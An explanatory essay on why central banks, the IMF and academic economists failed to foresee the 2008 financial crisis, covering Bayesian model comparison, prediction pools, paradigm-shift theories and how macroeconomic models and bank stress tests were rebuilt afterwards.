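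Besley and Hennessy included a more concrete account in a second letter, written after another forum. According to this account, the Bank of England concentrated on monetary policy and cut back its financial stability wing, the Financial Services Authority looked at how firms conducted their business, and the Treasury failed in its job of bringing everything together. The letters are useful testimony, but they summarise discussions among insiders, some from the bodies that had missed the danger, and insiders may like an explanation in which nobody in particular is at fault.

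Comparing the United States and Britain weakens the case against separating supervision from interest-rate setting. The Federal Reserve did both, Britain divided them between institutions, and both countries missed the danger. American supervisors attended the interest-rate setters' meeting in June 2005, so their absence from such meetings can't fully explain the American failure.

### What the IMF's evaluators found

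*IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, covers 2004 to 2007 and draws on internal documents, interviews, focus groups and workshops. The evaluators asked whether the IMF had identified the weaknesses that made the financial system fragile and had warned its members. They did not expect it to have predicted the crisis or its timing. They concluded that it had given few clear warnings. As late as April 2007, its main message was optimistic.

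The evidence that departments worked in silos is fairly solid because it comes from the IMF's own publications. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office found that the *Global Financial Stability Report* had described some of the risks that later materialised, but only in general terms and without estimating their size. The *World Economic Outlook*, the IMF's other flagship report, did not address them. In a staff survey, one respondent said communication with specialist departments, mainly the one for capital markets, needed to improve.

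Groupthink, the tendency of close-knit groups to stop questioning their shared assumptions, is harder to establish, because economists working alone with the same decade of calm data might have been just as optimistic. In their response to the evaluation, IMF staff said that they had cited many of the vulnerabilities but misjudged their importance for the system as a whole (IMF, 2011). That misjudgment would not require anyone to have kept quiet. A separate evaluation provides more direct evidence of pressure to conform. According to Duck of Minerva's blog post about it, *Groupthink at the IMF?*, more than half of the staff who took part agreed that the IMF altered research findings to fit in-house views.

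The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's evidence that the IMF was reluctant to contradict large members comes mostly from what people told it. Officials from many countries believed that the IMF criticised emerging and smaller economies much more harshly than it criticised its largest shareholders. One staff member complained in the office's survey of having no incentive to be too critical and asked for "less pressure to make authorities happy".

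After the Asian crisis of the late 1990s, the IMF introduced a Vulnerability Exercise, a regular check for signs of trouble. It left out the advanced economies, even though members of its board and others called for their inclusion. The exclusion may have reflected deference, or a sincere belief that rich countries no longer had such crises. The evaluators say only that political constraints "may" have had some impact, and that caution seems about right.

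### The incentives of academic economists

Academic economists were also late to see the crisis, although universities had no powerful shareholders to please. In *Economists in the 2008 financial crisis*, Levy, Mayer and Raviv (2022) applied topic models to working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research, a large American research organisation, and described economists as "slow to see, fast to act".

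David Colander, Thomas Lux and others wrote *The Financial Crisis and the Systemic Failure of Academic Economics* (2009), usually known as the Dahlem report, after a week of discussion at a workshop. The report blames the profession's focus on models that by design disregard what drives real markets, and says that economists failed to tell the public about the limits of these models. Its keywords include "academic moral hazard". Insurers use "moral hazard" to mean the carelessness of people who do not bear the losses from their own risks. Applied to economists, the term suggests that someone can publish a model without banks, win promotion for it and face no consequences when a central bank relies on it.

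The report calls itself an opinion paper, so it is better read as an argument than as evidence. The same goes for the Progressive Economics Forum's *A Better Letter to the Queen* (2009), which rejected the talk of a failed collective imagination and accused the economics profession of becoming arrogant and closed-minded. The report's argument does fit Golub and colleagues' finding that the Federal Reserve ranked and paid some of its researchers on a points system for articles in prestigious journals. Those researchers had little reason to follow the details of the mortgage market. But the banks also employed many analysts who didn't need to publish in journals, and the banks bought the securities anyway. Academic incentives therefore can't explain why almost everybody was surprised, though they may explain why economists did not build the models.

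### The warnings and the replies to them

Two months after the committee discussed housing, central bankers met at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, for an annual conference devoted that year to Greenspan's legacy. Raghuram Rajan, then head of research at the IMF, presented *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (Rajan, 2005), arguing that economies might in some conditions be more exposed to turmoil from the financial sector than in the past. Pay schemes rewarded investment managers for short-term profits and for following the herd, which encouraged them to take risks that rarely materialised but could be disastrous. Rajan suggested changing those incentives, though he thought financial development had, on net, made the world much better off.

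Rajan's paper had a cool reception at the conference. In *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (2005), Donald Kohn, a governor of the Federal Reserve, defended what he called the Greenspan doctrine, roughly the belief that private interest and technological change serve the public well in a stable economy. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, said he found Rajan's premise largely misguided. Rajan had said at the outset that he was giving his personal views, and the IMF's official outlook remained optimistic. He was the IMF's own head of research, and his public warning had so little effect on its message that the episode supports the finding about silos better than the survey comments do.

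An older warning came from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. In *Whither monetary and financial stability?*, first presented at Jackson Hole in 2003, Borio and White (2004) argued that low inflation did not guarantee a stable financial system. Credit and asset prices could rise dangerously while consumer prices stayed stable, so a central bank might have to raise interest rates even with inflation under control. White later traced such concerns in the BIS's annual reports back to the mid-1990s. According to him, central bankers who worried about these matters at all considered them mainly a job for regulators.

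The Federal Reserve had reasons for not trying to stop bubbles in advance. Greenspan said in 2004 that it was far from obvious that a central bank could stop a bubble without doing serious damage, even if it spotted the bubble early, and that dealing with the aftermath of the technology boom had apparently worked. Economists who knew about a financial mechanism could also oppose acting on it in advance. Bernanke and Gertler, who had worked on the financial accelerator, argued that central banks should concentrate on inflation and not try to correct asset prices.

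This answer was weak because the cleaning up relied on rate cuts, which do not make borrowing cheaper if the credit spread rises by more than the cut. The policymakers' reason for not worrying about finance therefore depended on the same omission as their models.

### Did the warnings deserve more attention at the time?

Everybody who studies this period knows how it ended, which affects what they look for. Golub and colleagues counted mentions of subprime mortgages because 2008 had shown that they mattered. The IMF's evaluators acknowledge that they used hindsight, since their aim was to learn lessons. A reader of the same documents in 2006 would have found many other worries and no indication of which to believe.

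Some of those worries were mistaken. The IMF did warn its members in these years, mainly that large trade imbalances could cause a sharp fall in the dollar and a global recession. The recession came, but from a different cause, and the dollar rose in the second half of 2008. After the crisis, critics predicted that very low interest rates and large-scale bond buying would fail to reduce unemployment and would end in financial ruin. *The New Monetary Policy Revolution*, a 2021 study that compares the views of the IMF and the BIS, finds these critics wrong on both counts. White, who was right before 2008, has kept warning that such policies create future instability. Whether that is a false alarm depends on how long one is prepared to wait, as it did with the BIS's warnings in the ten years before 2007.

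Nobody appears to have systematically counted the period's true and false warnings, so nobody can say how reliable they were. False warnings matter because they make each warning weaker evidence of a crisis. Suppose a country has a financial crisis once in 40 years, and an adviser warns before every crisis but also in one quiet year out of five. Over 40 years, the adviser gives one correct warning and about eight false ones, so a warning should raise a central bank's estimate of the chance of a crisis from 2.5 per cent to about 11 per cent.

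Whether to act on a warning depends on the cost of acting. With an 11 per cent chance that the adviser is right, preventing a crisis that would cost 10 per cent of a year's output has an expected benefit of 1.1 per cent. If a rise in interest rates costs 1 per cent, it is barely worthwhile even if it always prevents the crisis, and does more harm than good if it works only half the time. Greenspan's reluctance to raise rates on such warnings was therefore defensible. But an 11 per cent chance easily justifies a few months of staff time to trace what would happen if the adviser were right.

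### Would better institutions have changed the models?

Several of the proposed repairs had already been partly tried before the crisis. In June 2005, supervisors and dissenters joined a long discussion of housing, and most committee members still came away reassured. Bernanke, who succeeded Greenspan as chairman in 2006, had a more inclusive style and a deep knowledge of financial frictions, yet Golub and colleagues find no increase in discussion of mortgage finance until the crisis began. In December 2006 Bernanke observed that housing and the other weak sector made up only about 15 per cent of the economy. These are isolated cases and prove little, but they suggest that more open discussion would not have been enough.

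The IMF's record suggests the same thing. Since the crisis, it has added advanced economies to its Vulnerability Exercise and made regular assessments of the most important financial sectors compulsory. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office welcomed these steps, but noted that the IMF had seen the need for similar ones after earlier crises. The Japan Times' *Airing IMF's dirty laundry* (2016), a comment on a later evaluation, describes the same pattern in the euro area, where IMF staff sometimes pointed to booming credit but played down its implications because they thought Europe was different.

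Better institutions would probably have helped most with recognising the size of the exposure. Christiano and colleagues say that economists had not realised how large shadow banking had become, but the Federal Reserve's financial accounts recorded the boom in mortgage-backed securities, which reached about a fifth of annual output by 2007. Someone with the time and authority to follow those figures could have asked who held the securities and how the holders had paid for them. The committee spent its two days in June 2005 mostly on whether houses were overpriced, a hard question on which its experts disagreed. It could have left that question open and still asked which lenders would fail if prices fell by a fifth.

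## How can a model with a missing mechanism keep passing its tests?

The data did little to help central banks and economists notice that their models lacked a crisis mechanism. In quiet years, a model without one makes nearly the same predictions as a model with one, so decades of checking may give little reason to prefer either.

### Eighty calm quarters and one crisis

Suppose an economist has two models of the same economy and initially thinks they are equally likely to be right. Model F includes a financial mechanism and gives a crisis a 1 per cent chance in each quarter, or about one crisis every 25 years. Model N leaves the mechanism out and gives a crisis a 0.01 per cent chance in each quarter, or about one every 2,500 years. Both models treat quarters as independent.

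Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs, tells the economist to multiply the odds by the ratio of the probabilities that the models gave to what happened. A calm quarter has a probability of 0.99 under F and 0.9999 under N. For 80 calm quarters in a row, the calculation is

F: 0.99^80 = 0.448

N: 0.9999^80 = 0.992

0.992 / 0.448 = 2.2

Twenty years of calm therefore favour N by only 2.2 to 1, which makes N 69 per cent likely. N has passed every test, but so has F, because a calm stretch that long had a 45 per cent chance under F. The economist would need 296 calm quarters, or 74 years, to be 95 per cent sure of N.

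Then a crisis occurs, which had a probability of 0.01 under F and 0.0001 under N, so this one quarter favours F by 100 to 1. Dividing 100 by N's earlier lead of 2.2 to 1 gives odds of about 45 to 1 for F, or a probability of 98 per cent.

The starting odds matter too. An economist who began at 99 to 1 in favour of N would reach 219 to 1 after the calm years and still favour N by 2.2 to 1 after the crisis quarter. This economist could call the crisis bad luck without making an arithmetic mistake.

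The forecast also depends on how the economist uses the odds. Just before the crisis, an economist who weights both models by their probabilities puts the chance of a crisis next quarter at 0.32 per cent, while one who keeps only the more likely model, N, puts it at 0.01 per cent. The calm data justified only a mild preference for N, and the second economist lost nearly all of the warning by treating that preference as settled.

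Shorter records are even weaker evidence. If each trial is the release of an AI model rather than a quarter, 20 releases without a disaster favour N by only about 1.2 to 1.

### When the right model is not on the list

The crisis can favour F only if the economist had thought of F. If N is the only candidate, its probability is 100 per cent both before and after the crisis. Suppose the economist also considers a model M, which gives a crisis a 0.05 per cent chance per quarter. After 80 calm quarters and one crisis, the odds are 4.8 to 1 for M over N. Bayes' rule compares candidates only with one another, so M can win just by being less wrong than N. The economist now expects a crisis every 500 years, although under F the expected interval would be 25 years.

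More data does not necessarily solve this problem. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied what happens to a Bayesian's beliefs as observations pile up and none of the candidates is true. Under certain conditions, the beliefs end up confined to a particular set of candidates, which depends on the model, on what the Bayesian considered possible at the start and on the actual process. The set can contain more than one candidate, and Berk gives an example in which beliefs never settle down within it. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, prove a similar result for much larger families of candidates. Beliefs gather around the candidates with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, which is

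D = Σ p(x) log[p(x) / q(x)]

Here p(x) is the true probability of outcome x, q(x) is the probability that the candidate gives it, and the sum runs over all outcomes. If a model's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, D is the average amount by which the score of the true distribution would exceed the candidate's. D is zero only if p and q match. When a single candidate has the smallest D, the Bayesian can become almost certain of it, even though it is false.

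For example, suppose that the chance of a crisis is 5 per cent in quarters when debt is high, which is one quarter in five, and zero in all other quarters. An economist records debt and crises but considers only models in which the risk is constant. With enough data, the economist becomes almost certain that the risk is 1 per cent, the long-run average. This model predicts the right number of crises per century, but it understates the risk fivefold when debt is high and overstates it the rest of the time. A central bank that relied on it would see no reason to restrain borrowing. Sorting the crises by debt level would reveal the error, but updating within the constant-risk models gives the economist no reason to do so.

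A neuroscience study, *Cellular connectomes as arbiters of local circuit models in the cerebral cortex*, shows the same effect in simulations. The researchers generated a wiring diagram of nerve cells from one model, removed that model from the list of candidates and ran a Bayesian comparison of the rest. Although none of the remaining models was right, the probability concentrated on one or two of them, apparently the ones most similar to the missing model, rather than spreading evenly. The comparison still helped rule models out, since almost all the models that ended with zero probability were those least similar to the missing one.

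D also doesn't measure how much damage an error does. Suppose that neither of two models is true. The one without finance scores 0.05 better in every ordinary quarter, the one with finance scores 3 better in a crisis quarter, and one quarter in 100 is a crisis. Over 100 quarters, the model without finance gains 4.95 and loses 3. It is therefore closer to the truth as measured by D, and the odds in its favour grow about sevenfold every 25 years, even as crises accumulate. A central bank might still much prefer the model with finance, because a bad forecast in a crisis does far more damage than a slightly worse forecast in an ordinary quarter.

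### A comparison of two real models

Del Negro, Hasegawa and Schorfheide (2016), in *Dynamic prediction pools*, made this kind of comparison with two real macroeconomic models. Both were DSGE models based on the one by Smets and Wouters, but only one included financial frictions. The model with frictions forecast output growth and inflation from 1992 to 2011 better in periods of financial distress, but did not do as well in tranquil ones.

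*Combining Models for Forecasting and Policy Analysis* (2015), a post on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, shows what each model would have forecast on 10 January 2009, when official output figures ran only to the third quarter of 2008. An economist using the model without frictions "would have had no clue" what was happening. The model with frictions predicted fourth-quarter output about as well as the Blue Chip survey of professional forecasters. It also predicted the sluggish recovery and low inflation that more or less followed. The main difference was that the model with frictions used a credit spread, the gap between the yields on medium-grade corporate bonds and ten-year government bonds.

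For long stretches between 1991 and 2011, however, the model without frictions forecast better. According to Liberty Street Economics, many macroeconomists before the crisis thought that credit spreads and other financial variables helped little in forecasting. The comparison suggests that this view was reasonable for the calm years. A modeller who chose between the two models by their accuracy in those years would have dropped the financial frictions.

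According to a reader's comment under the post, the chart of forecasting accuracy shows that the model without frictions often won by a little, while the model with frictions rarely won but did so by a lot. Counting the quarters each model won would hide the size of these differences.

Del Negro and colleagues propose to keep both models and let their weights change. In a dynamic prediction pool, the combined forecast is

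λ(t) × (forecast with frictions) + (1 − λ(t)) × (forecast without frictions)

where each forecast is a set of probabilities for different outcomes and the weight λ(t) moves between 0 and 1. Standard Bayesian weights assume that one model is right for all time, so they tend to end up close to 0 or 1 and then need a great deal of evidence to come back. The pool allows for the possibility that different models work best at different times. The researchers estimated each period's weight using only the data available at that point. During the Great Recession the weight moved to the model with frictions early enough for the pool to forecast nearly as well as that model alone.

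This is good evidence that a neglected mechanism is worth keeping in a second model even when it seems to add nothing, but weaker evidence that a pool would have saved forecasters in 2008. The researchers chose their two models after the crisis, when everybody knew that finance mattered. A bank that had only the frictionless model in 2006 would have had no second model to shift weight to. The sample also contains few turbulent periods; those named in the post are the end of the dot-com boom and the Great Recession. And by January 2009 investors had already driven credit spreads very high, so the model with frictions was detecting a crisis already under way, which is much easier than warning of one in 2006.

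### When do people give up a model?

Keeping several models in use takes effort, and most forecasters rely on one until something makes them change. Hong, Stein and Yu (2007), in *Simple Forecasts and Paradigm Shifts*, built a theory of this behaviour for the stock market. In their setting, a company's dividend depends on two pieces of public information, A and B, plus random noise:

dividend = A + B + noise

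Each investor believes that only one of the two matters. An investor who uses A compares its errors with those B would have made, and updates the probability that A is the right model. If that probability falls below a threshold, such as 5 per cent, the investor drops A and uses B alone. Because investors start by giving the true model, which includes both A and B, a probability of zero, no amount of data can lead them to it.

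In general, an investor's speed of learning is proportional to the square of the gap between the two simple models' forecasts. Say the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If A and B both equal 1, both models predict a dividend of 1. A dividend of 2 then teaches the investor nothing about which model to use, because both missed by 1. Now let A equal 1 and B equal −3, with a dividend of −2. The A model missed by 3 and the B model by only 1, which moves the odds towards B by a factor of about 55. An investor who was 90 per cent sure of A drops to 14 per cent, and a second dividend of the same size takes that below 1 per cent and triggers the switch.

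Comparing a model with others that leave out the same mechanism is unlikely to reveal the omission. If a central bank had compared several models in 2006, none of which had a working financial sector, it would have learned little from their agreement about the risk of a bank run.

The investor who switches models still makes errors. With A at 1 and B at −3, the best forecast is −2, but the investor now predicts −3 because the new model ignores A. People who abandon a model after a shock may therefore discard things it got right. Hong and colleagues also expect "revisionism," in which investors reread old public information and draw very different conclusions from it. Something similar happened after 2008, when people suddenly saw warnings in figures on mortgage securities that the Federal Reserve had been publishing for years.

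Hong and colleagues found support for several of their predictions in stock returns, but research economists may behave differently from investors. They also acknowledge that psychologists have not agreed on when and how people change their theories. The threshold is therefore an assumption, though studies of how stubbornly people defend their theories suggest that it should be low.

In *Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (Ortoleva, 2010), a single piece of unexpected news triggers the change. A person has a set of candidate beliefs, called priors, and a weight for each, but uses only the prior with the highest weight. When news arrives, the person checks the news's probability under the current prior. If that probability is above a threshold, the person updates the prior by Bayes' rule. If it is at or below the threshold, the person goes back to the full set, updates all the weights and picks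 the prior that now has the highest weight.

Under this rule, with a threshold of 1 in 1,000, calm quarters never trigger a review, because N gives each of them a 99.99 per cent chance. A crisis does, because N gave it a chance of 1 in 10,000. If the weights just before the crisis are 90 per cent for N and 10 per cent for F, multiplying each weight by the probability that the model gave to a crisis yields 0.00009 for N and 0.001 for F, so the person switches to F. If F had a weight of only half a per cent, the results would be about 0.0001 for N and 0.00005 for F, so the person would still review the choice but would keep N.

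Ortoleva's rule also covers events to which the current prior gave zero probability. Bayes' rule is undefined for these events because it would require dividing by zero. This is an advantage if Stiglitz is right that the pre-crisis models implied that a crisis could not happen. The threshold is awkward to apply, though, because any event is improbable if it is described in enough detail. For example, every model gives a tiny probability to growth of exactly 2.37 per cent, but observing that figure is not a reason to abandon a model.

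Both theories predict that people will keep a model for a long time and then change it abruptly, so how quickly economists turned to finance after 2008 doesn't show which theory is closer to the truth.

Abandoning a model in this way breaks Bayes' rule, which some would call irrational. A person who breaks the rule can, in principle, accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Weinstein (2012), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, shows that the possible losses are small if the person rarely changes models. Bervoets, Faure and Renou argue that some departures from Bayes' rule can help the learner in Berk's setting, where every candidate model may be wrong. So strict consistency with Bayes' rule seems a poor reason to keep a model that has just failed badly.

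### Where the replacement comes from

In all of this work, the replacement is already available. The prediction pool includes a second model, and the investor who gives up A can switch to B. Ortoleva requires every possible event to have positive probability under at least one prior in the set, and describes these priors as the ones the person finds "conceivable". The formal results show when a surprise should reopen the choice of model, but they cannot identify a mechanism that is missing from all the candidates.

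An economist could try to get round this by reserving some probability for "something is missing", as Ord and colleagues do for a flawed argument in a risk estimate. Suppose this catch-all starts at 5 per cent and N at 95 per cent, and a crisis has a 1 per cent chance per quarter if something is missing. After 80 calm quarters and one crisis, the catch-all has a probability of 70 per cent. That is a useful warning, but it depends on the 1 per cent, which was a guess. With a guess of 0.1 per cent, the catch-all reaches only 33 per cent. The economist doesn't learn what is missing in either case.

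The crisis itself does not reveal it either. A model that also gives slumps a 1 per cent chance per quarter, but has them start with a collapse in exports, would gain exactly as much from the crisis quarter as F does. Choosing between the two requires different evidence, such as which firms lost their funding and when. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the available evidence does not settle which theory to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates it with a correlation between violent video games and aggression in the playground, which could arise because a third factor, such as bullying or parental neglect, causes both.

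Stanford, a philosopher of science at the University of California, Irvine, argues that the most serious rivals to a theory are often ones that nobody has thought of yet. Earlier philosophers had tried to show that every theory has a rival that fits all possible evidence equally well, but they found few convincing examples. Stanford makes the weaker claim, based on the history of science, that scientists repeatedly accept a theory when another that nobody has thought of fits the evidence available at the time equally well. Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth fits this pattern, since he made it before anybody knew that radioactive decay heats the planet.

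In *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, Ruhmkorff replies that history gives no evidence of plausible unconceived alternatives in any particular field. Past scientists may often have missed rival theories, but that does not show that today's chemists, for example, are missing one. Ruhmkorff thinks the main challenge for those who believe current theories is to give evidence that such alternatives probably do not exist.

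The reply is a good answer to anybody who would dismiss a specific model because other models have failed. It is less helpful to someone who has to rely on the model, because it leaves them with a hard task. A calm record is not enough, since N had one too. They need evidence about the search for other mechanisms: who searched, what they knew, and whether they would have found one if it existed. Macroeconomists before 2008 would have failed this test for a simpler reason than the one that worries Stanford. The financial accelerator and the theory of bank runs had both been in print for years, so a search of the literature would have found them.

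## How were macroeconomic models rebuilt after 2008, and how well did it work?

Economists started with existing theories, and much of the early work was adding them to the models that central banks used. Later work changed the models more fundamentally by giving banks their own balance sheets and dropping the assumption that the economy always stays close to normal. Meanwhile, regulators began to test banks directly. The next big surprise was the inflation of 2021 and 2022, which had causes mostly outside finance.

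### Adding a known friction

The smallest change was to keep the New Keynesian model and add the financial accelerator, in which falling asset prices weaken borrowers' finances and make credit more expensive. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's DSGE model does this, and is a variant of the model in *Risk Shocks*, a 2014 paper by Lawrence Christiano, Roberto Motto and Massimo Rostagno.

"Risk" here means how widely the fortunes of individual firms differ. Suppose two firms each produce 100 and owe 80, so both can repay. Now suppose one will produce 130 and the other 70, but nobody knows in advance which. Total output is still 200, but the weaker firm can't repay in full, and its lender has to spend, say, 5 to find out what is left. To still collect a total of 160 after that expense, lenders must ask each firm for 95. On those terms firms borrow less and buy less capital, the price of capital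 falls, and a recession follows. Without financial frictions, the same rise in risk would have no effect on total output.

Christiano, Motto and Rostagno attribute 60 per cent of the variance of US business cycles to such shocks. An earlier study had attributed about half of the variation in output to changes in how efficiently the economy produces new capital. Christiano and colleagues say the difference comes from the data used. The stock market tends to fall in a recession, but it would rise if the recession had begun because new capital had become harder to produce, since existing capital would be scarcer. When they include financial data such as share prices in the estimate, the contribution of these capital-supply shocks drops to 13 per cent.

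The 60 per cent figure is an estimate from one model, which still takes the risk shocks as given. An economist can use the model to infer that risk jumped in 2008, but not to explain why the financial system had become so fragile. Even so, risk shocks are an improvement on the unexplained wedge in the Smets-Wouters model, because a rise in risk should have effects that economists can check for, such as a wider spread of returns across firms.

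The New York Fed's model also did fairly well in practice. According to a 2018 study that Christiano and colleagues cite, its real-time forecasts of growth and inflation were about as accurate as private forecasters', and it predicted the slow recovery better than the median member of the Fed's interest-rate committee did. These results come from the aftermath of a crisis, though, so they don't show how well the model would do in the years before one.

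### Giving banks a balance sheet

In the accelerator model, trouble starts with the firms that borrow. Mark Gertler and Peter Karadi published a model in 2011 in which it can start with the banks. Bankers in this model could take part of the bank's assets for themselves, so depositors lend only if the bankers have enough of their own money at stake. This limits a bank's assets to some multiple of its capital.

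Suppose, for simplicity, that the limit stays at four times capital. A bank with capital of 25 and deposits of 75 can hold assets of 100. If those assets lose 5 per cent of their value, its capital falls to 20 and its limit to 80. It still holds 95, so it has to sell 15, three times what it lost. If every bank sells at once, prices fall again. The central bank does not face this limit, so it can lend when private banks cannot. Economists could therefore use the model to analyse the emergency lending that the Federal Reserve had improvised during the crisis.

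Bank runs came later, in a model that Gertler and Nobuhiro Kiyotaki published in 2015. Christiano and colleagues base their balance sheet of the shadow banks on it:

| | Before house prices fall | After |
|---|---|---|
| Assets at normal prices | 120 | 110 |
| Debts | 100 | 100 |
| Net worth at normal prices | 20 | 10 |
| Assets in a fire sale | more than 100 | 95 |
| Net worth in a fire sale | positive | −5 |

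The fire-sale price is low because all the shadow banks are selling, which leaves only buyers with little experience of valuing such assets. These buyers pay 95 instead of the normal 110, a discount of about 14 per cent. If that discount were the same at every level, a run would become possible once the assets were worth less than about 116 at normal prices, a fall of only 3.5 per cent from 120. The shadow banks would become insolvent at normal prices only after their assets had fallen by 17 per cent, to 100. While the assets are worth between 100 and 116, the banks' survival depends on what creditors expect other creditors to do.

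Gertler and Kiyotaki assume that the probability of a run is proportional to what creditors would lose in one. With assets of 110, creditors would lose 5. With assets of 105 and the same discount, they would lose about 9, so a run would be nearly twice as likely. In the table's second column, if the shadow banks had owed 90 instead of 100, the fire sale would have covered their debts and a run could not have happened.

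If outside buyers would pay 101 instead of 95, the same balance sheet would be safe. In a 2017 draft of their paper, Christiano and colleagues say that this price depends on the structure of the whole economy and is hard to imagine estimating without a DSGE model. They also argue that such a model can draw on data from ordinary times, whereas an estimate based on a handful of past crises would be extremely imprecise.

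But data from calm years do little to distinguish a model with frequent crises from one with hardly any, so much of the added precision must come from the modeller's assumptions. Christiano and colleagues themselves call these crisis models "still in their infancy". They find it implausible, for example, to assume that people know what can happen in a crisis and how likely each outcome is, when most people see very few crises in a lifetime.

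### Leaving the steady state

In *A Macroeconomic Model with a Financial Sector* (2014), Markus Brunnermeier and Yuliy Sannikov used a different solution method, which shows how an economy behaves at any distance from its steady state, not only close to it. In their model, experts manage capital better than anyone else but have to borrow to buy it. Near the steady state, the experts have enough wealth to absorb losses, so small shocks fade and a linear approximation would look adequate. After heavy losses, they have to sell capital to less productive owners. Asset prices then fall and become more volatile, and the economy can stay depressed for a long time.

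Brunnermeier and Sannikov call one of their results the volatility paradox. When outside shocks become smaller, the experts borrow more, so the system can remain just as prone to crises. This is close to Minsky's claim that calm periods lead to crises, but Brunnermeier and Sannikov derive it from the behaviour of people who plan ahead, as DSGE modellers had wanted. But their model is small and abstract, with far fewer variables than a central bank needs for a quarterly forecast.

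Larger models also had to allow for the floor under interest rates, which the Federal Reserve had reached in 2008. The floor changes the predicted effect of government spending. Normally, extra spending pushes up inflation, the central bank raises interest rates by more than the rise in inflation, and private spending falls. Output then rises by less than the government spends. At the floor, the central bank already wants a lower rate than it can set, so it does not respond to the extra inflation. Borrowing becomes cheaper in real terms, and private spending rises too. In the version Christiano and colleagues describe, a dollar of government spending then adds much more than a dollar to output. A government using a model without the floor could have rejected a stimulus that it would have supported if the same model had included the floor.

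Other economists replaced the single representative household with many households, some of which cannot borrow. In these heterogeneous-agent New Keynesian (HANK) models, an interest rate cut changes the spending of only a few households at first. Most of its effect comes later, as that spending becomes other people's income.

### Testing the banks themselves

American regulators could not wait for better models, so in early 2009 they ran a stress test on the country's 19 largest bank holding companies, using a scenario in which house prices fell by 22 per cent that year. In May they published the results, which estimated possible losses of about $600 billion over two years, and required ten of the companies to raise a combined $75 billion in capital. The Treasury was prepared to supply the money if investors would not.

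The regulators were now asking which lenders would fail if house prices fell, a question the Federal Reserve's committee had not asked in June 2005. A stress test doesn't require a probability for the scenario or a theory of what would cause it, so regulators can use one to guard against a danger that their models leave out, but they still have to think of the scenario. The Federal Reserve's severe scenario for 2022 assumed very low interest rates. In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank collapsed after rising rates had cut the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The bank was not yet subject to the test, but a test based on that scenario would have revealed little about its weakness.

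A test can also pass a bank that is vulnerable to a run. The shadow banks in the table are solvent, with assets of 110 and debts of 100. A regulator who takes asset prices as given and examines each bank separately would find nothing wrong, because the danger appears only when the banks all sell together.

Governments therefore set up bodies to watch the financial system as a whole. The United States created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in 2010, the European Union followed with its Systemic Risk Board, and Britain put a Financial Policy Committee inside the Bank of England. Governments also began to collect data that had been missing. American regulators required large hedge funds to report their borrowing, and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, started measuring lending outside banks each year.

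These changes address the ignorance about shadow banks that Christiano and colleagues blame for the crisis. They may have mattered more than any of the new equations, but their effect is hard to measure. Banks came through the 2020 pandemic without a repeat of 2008, but governments and central banks gave borrowers and markets enormous support, so the pandemic was not a clean test of the changes. The gap in knowledge also remains. The Bank of England (2026) was still developing an exercise to explore how private credit (lending by investment funds and other non-banks) would perform under stress, and called its approach a "world first".

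### Patching or rebuilding?

Stiglitz objects to the additions to DSGE models partly because of how modellers judge them. He quotes the economist Anton Korinek, who points out that modellers often check whether a model reproduces the usual size of fluctuations and how variables move together. Crises are rare and extreme, so these averages describe them badly, and a good model of crises might do worse on such a check than a model that leaves crises out. Stiglitz also argues that each new feature makes a model harder to interpret, and that the newer nonlinear versions still omit crucial features.

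Christiano and colleagues reply that modern modellers use standard statistical methods, many of which draw on everything the model implies about the data, rather than arbitrarily picking a few averages. This answers the charge of arbitrariness but not the point about crises, because many small gains in quiet quarters can still outweigh a large failure in a crisis under a standard likelihood score.

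Christiano and colleagues also list models from before 2008 in which credit and interest-rate spreads were central, and conclude that Stiglitz's criticisms "are not informed". The list refutes the claim that no DSGE model had these features. But in the 2017 draft, they concede that the criticism is "certainly true" of the standard 2005 model. The existence of specialist models doesn't show that the models central banks relied on included the mechanism.

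Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the IMF, proposed that economists use different models for basic theory, a shared core, policy advice, quick intuition and forecasting. In a passage that Stiglitz quotes, Blanchard says that core models should capture the essential behaviour of firms and people and "not try to capture all relevant dynamics". David Vines and Samuel Wills, who organised a project on rebuilding macroeconomic theory, also expected economics to become more pluralist, but they wanted changes to the core model too, including financial frictions, differences between households, limits on how well people foresee the future, and a credit spread.

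The modellers reply that someone still has to combine the small models' results. Suppose that in one small model a weaker currency helps exporters, and in another it hurts firms with foreign debts. A policymaker needs to know which effect is larger. Christiano and colleagues accept that small models build intuition, but say that combining them takes informal judgement that nobody else can inspect, whereas the assumptions of a single large model are open to criticism. They also argue that DSGE models are "meeting the market test" because central banks use them widely. This last argument is weak, because before 2008 central banks also used models that left out banks.

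### The inflation of 2021 and 2022

The best-documented test of the rebuilt models comes from Britain. In August 2021 the Bank of England forecast that inflation would peak at 4 per cent at the end of the year and then return gradually to the Bank's 2 per cent target. Inflation reached 10.8 per cent in the last quarter of 2022, 8.2 percentage points above the forecast for that quarter. The Bank then asked Ben Bernanke to review its methods.

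Bernanke's review, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024), compared the Bank's inflation forecasts with those of its peers. The Bank's typical error one year ahead was 0.64 percentage points from 2015 to 2019 and 4.6 points from the second quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2023. Over the later period, the typical error was 5.0 points at the European Central Bank and 3.1 points at the Bank of Canada. Outside forecasters of British inflation did no better than the Bank, and their errors had a correlation of 0.97 with the Bank's. Bernanke concluded that global shocks were the main cause and that unusually large errors were probably inevitable.

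However, central banks may have made similar errors because their models left out the same things, and Bernanke acknowledges that any deficiencies in method were common among central banks. The Bank's main model, a DSGE model called COMPASS, had no detailed energy sector. It also fixed long-run inflation expectations at 2 per cent, so its forecasts tended to show inflation returning to target.

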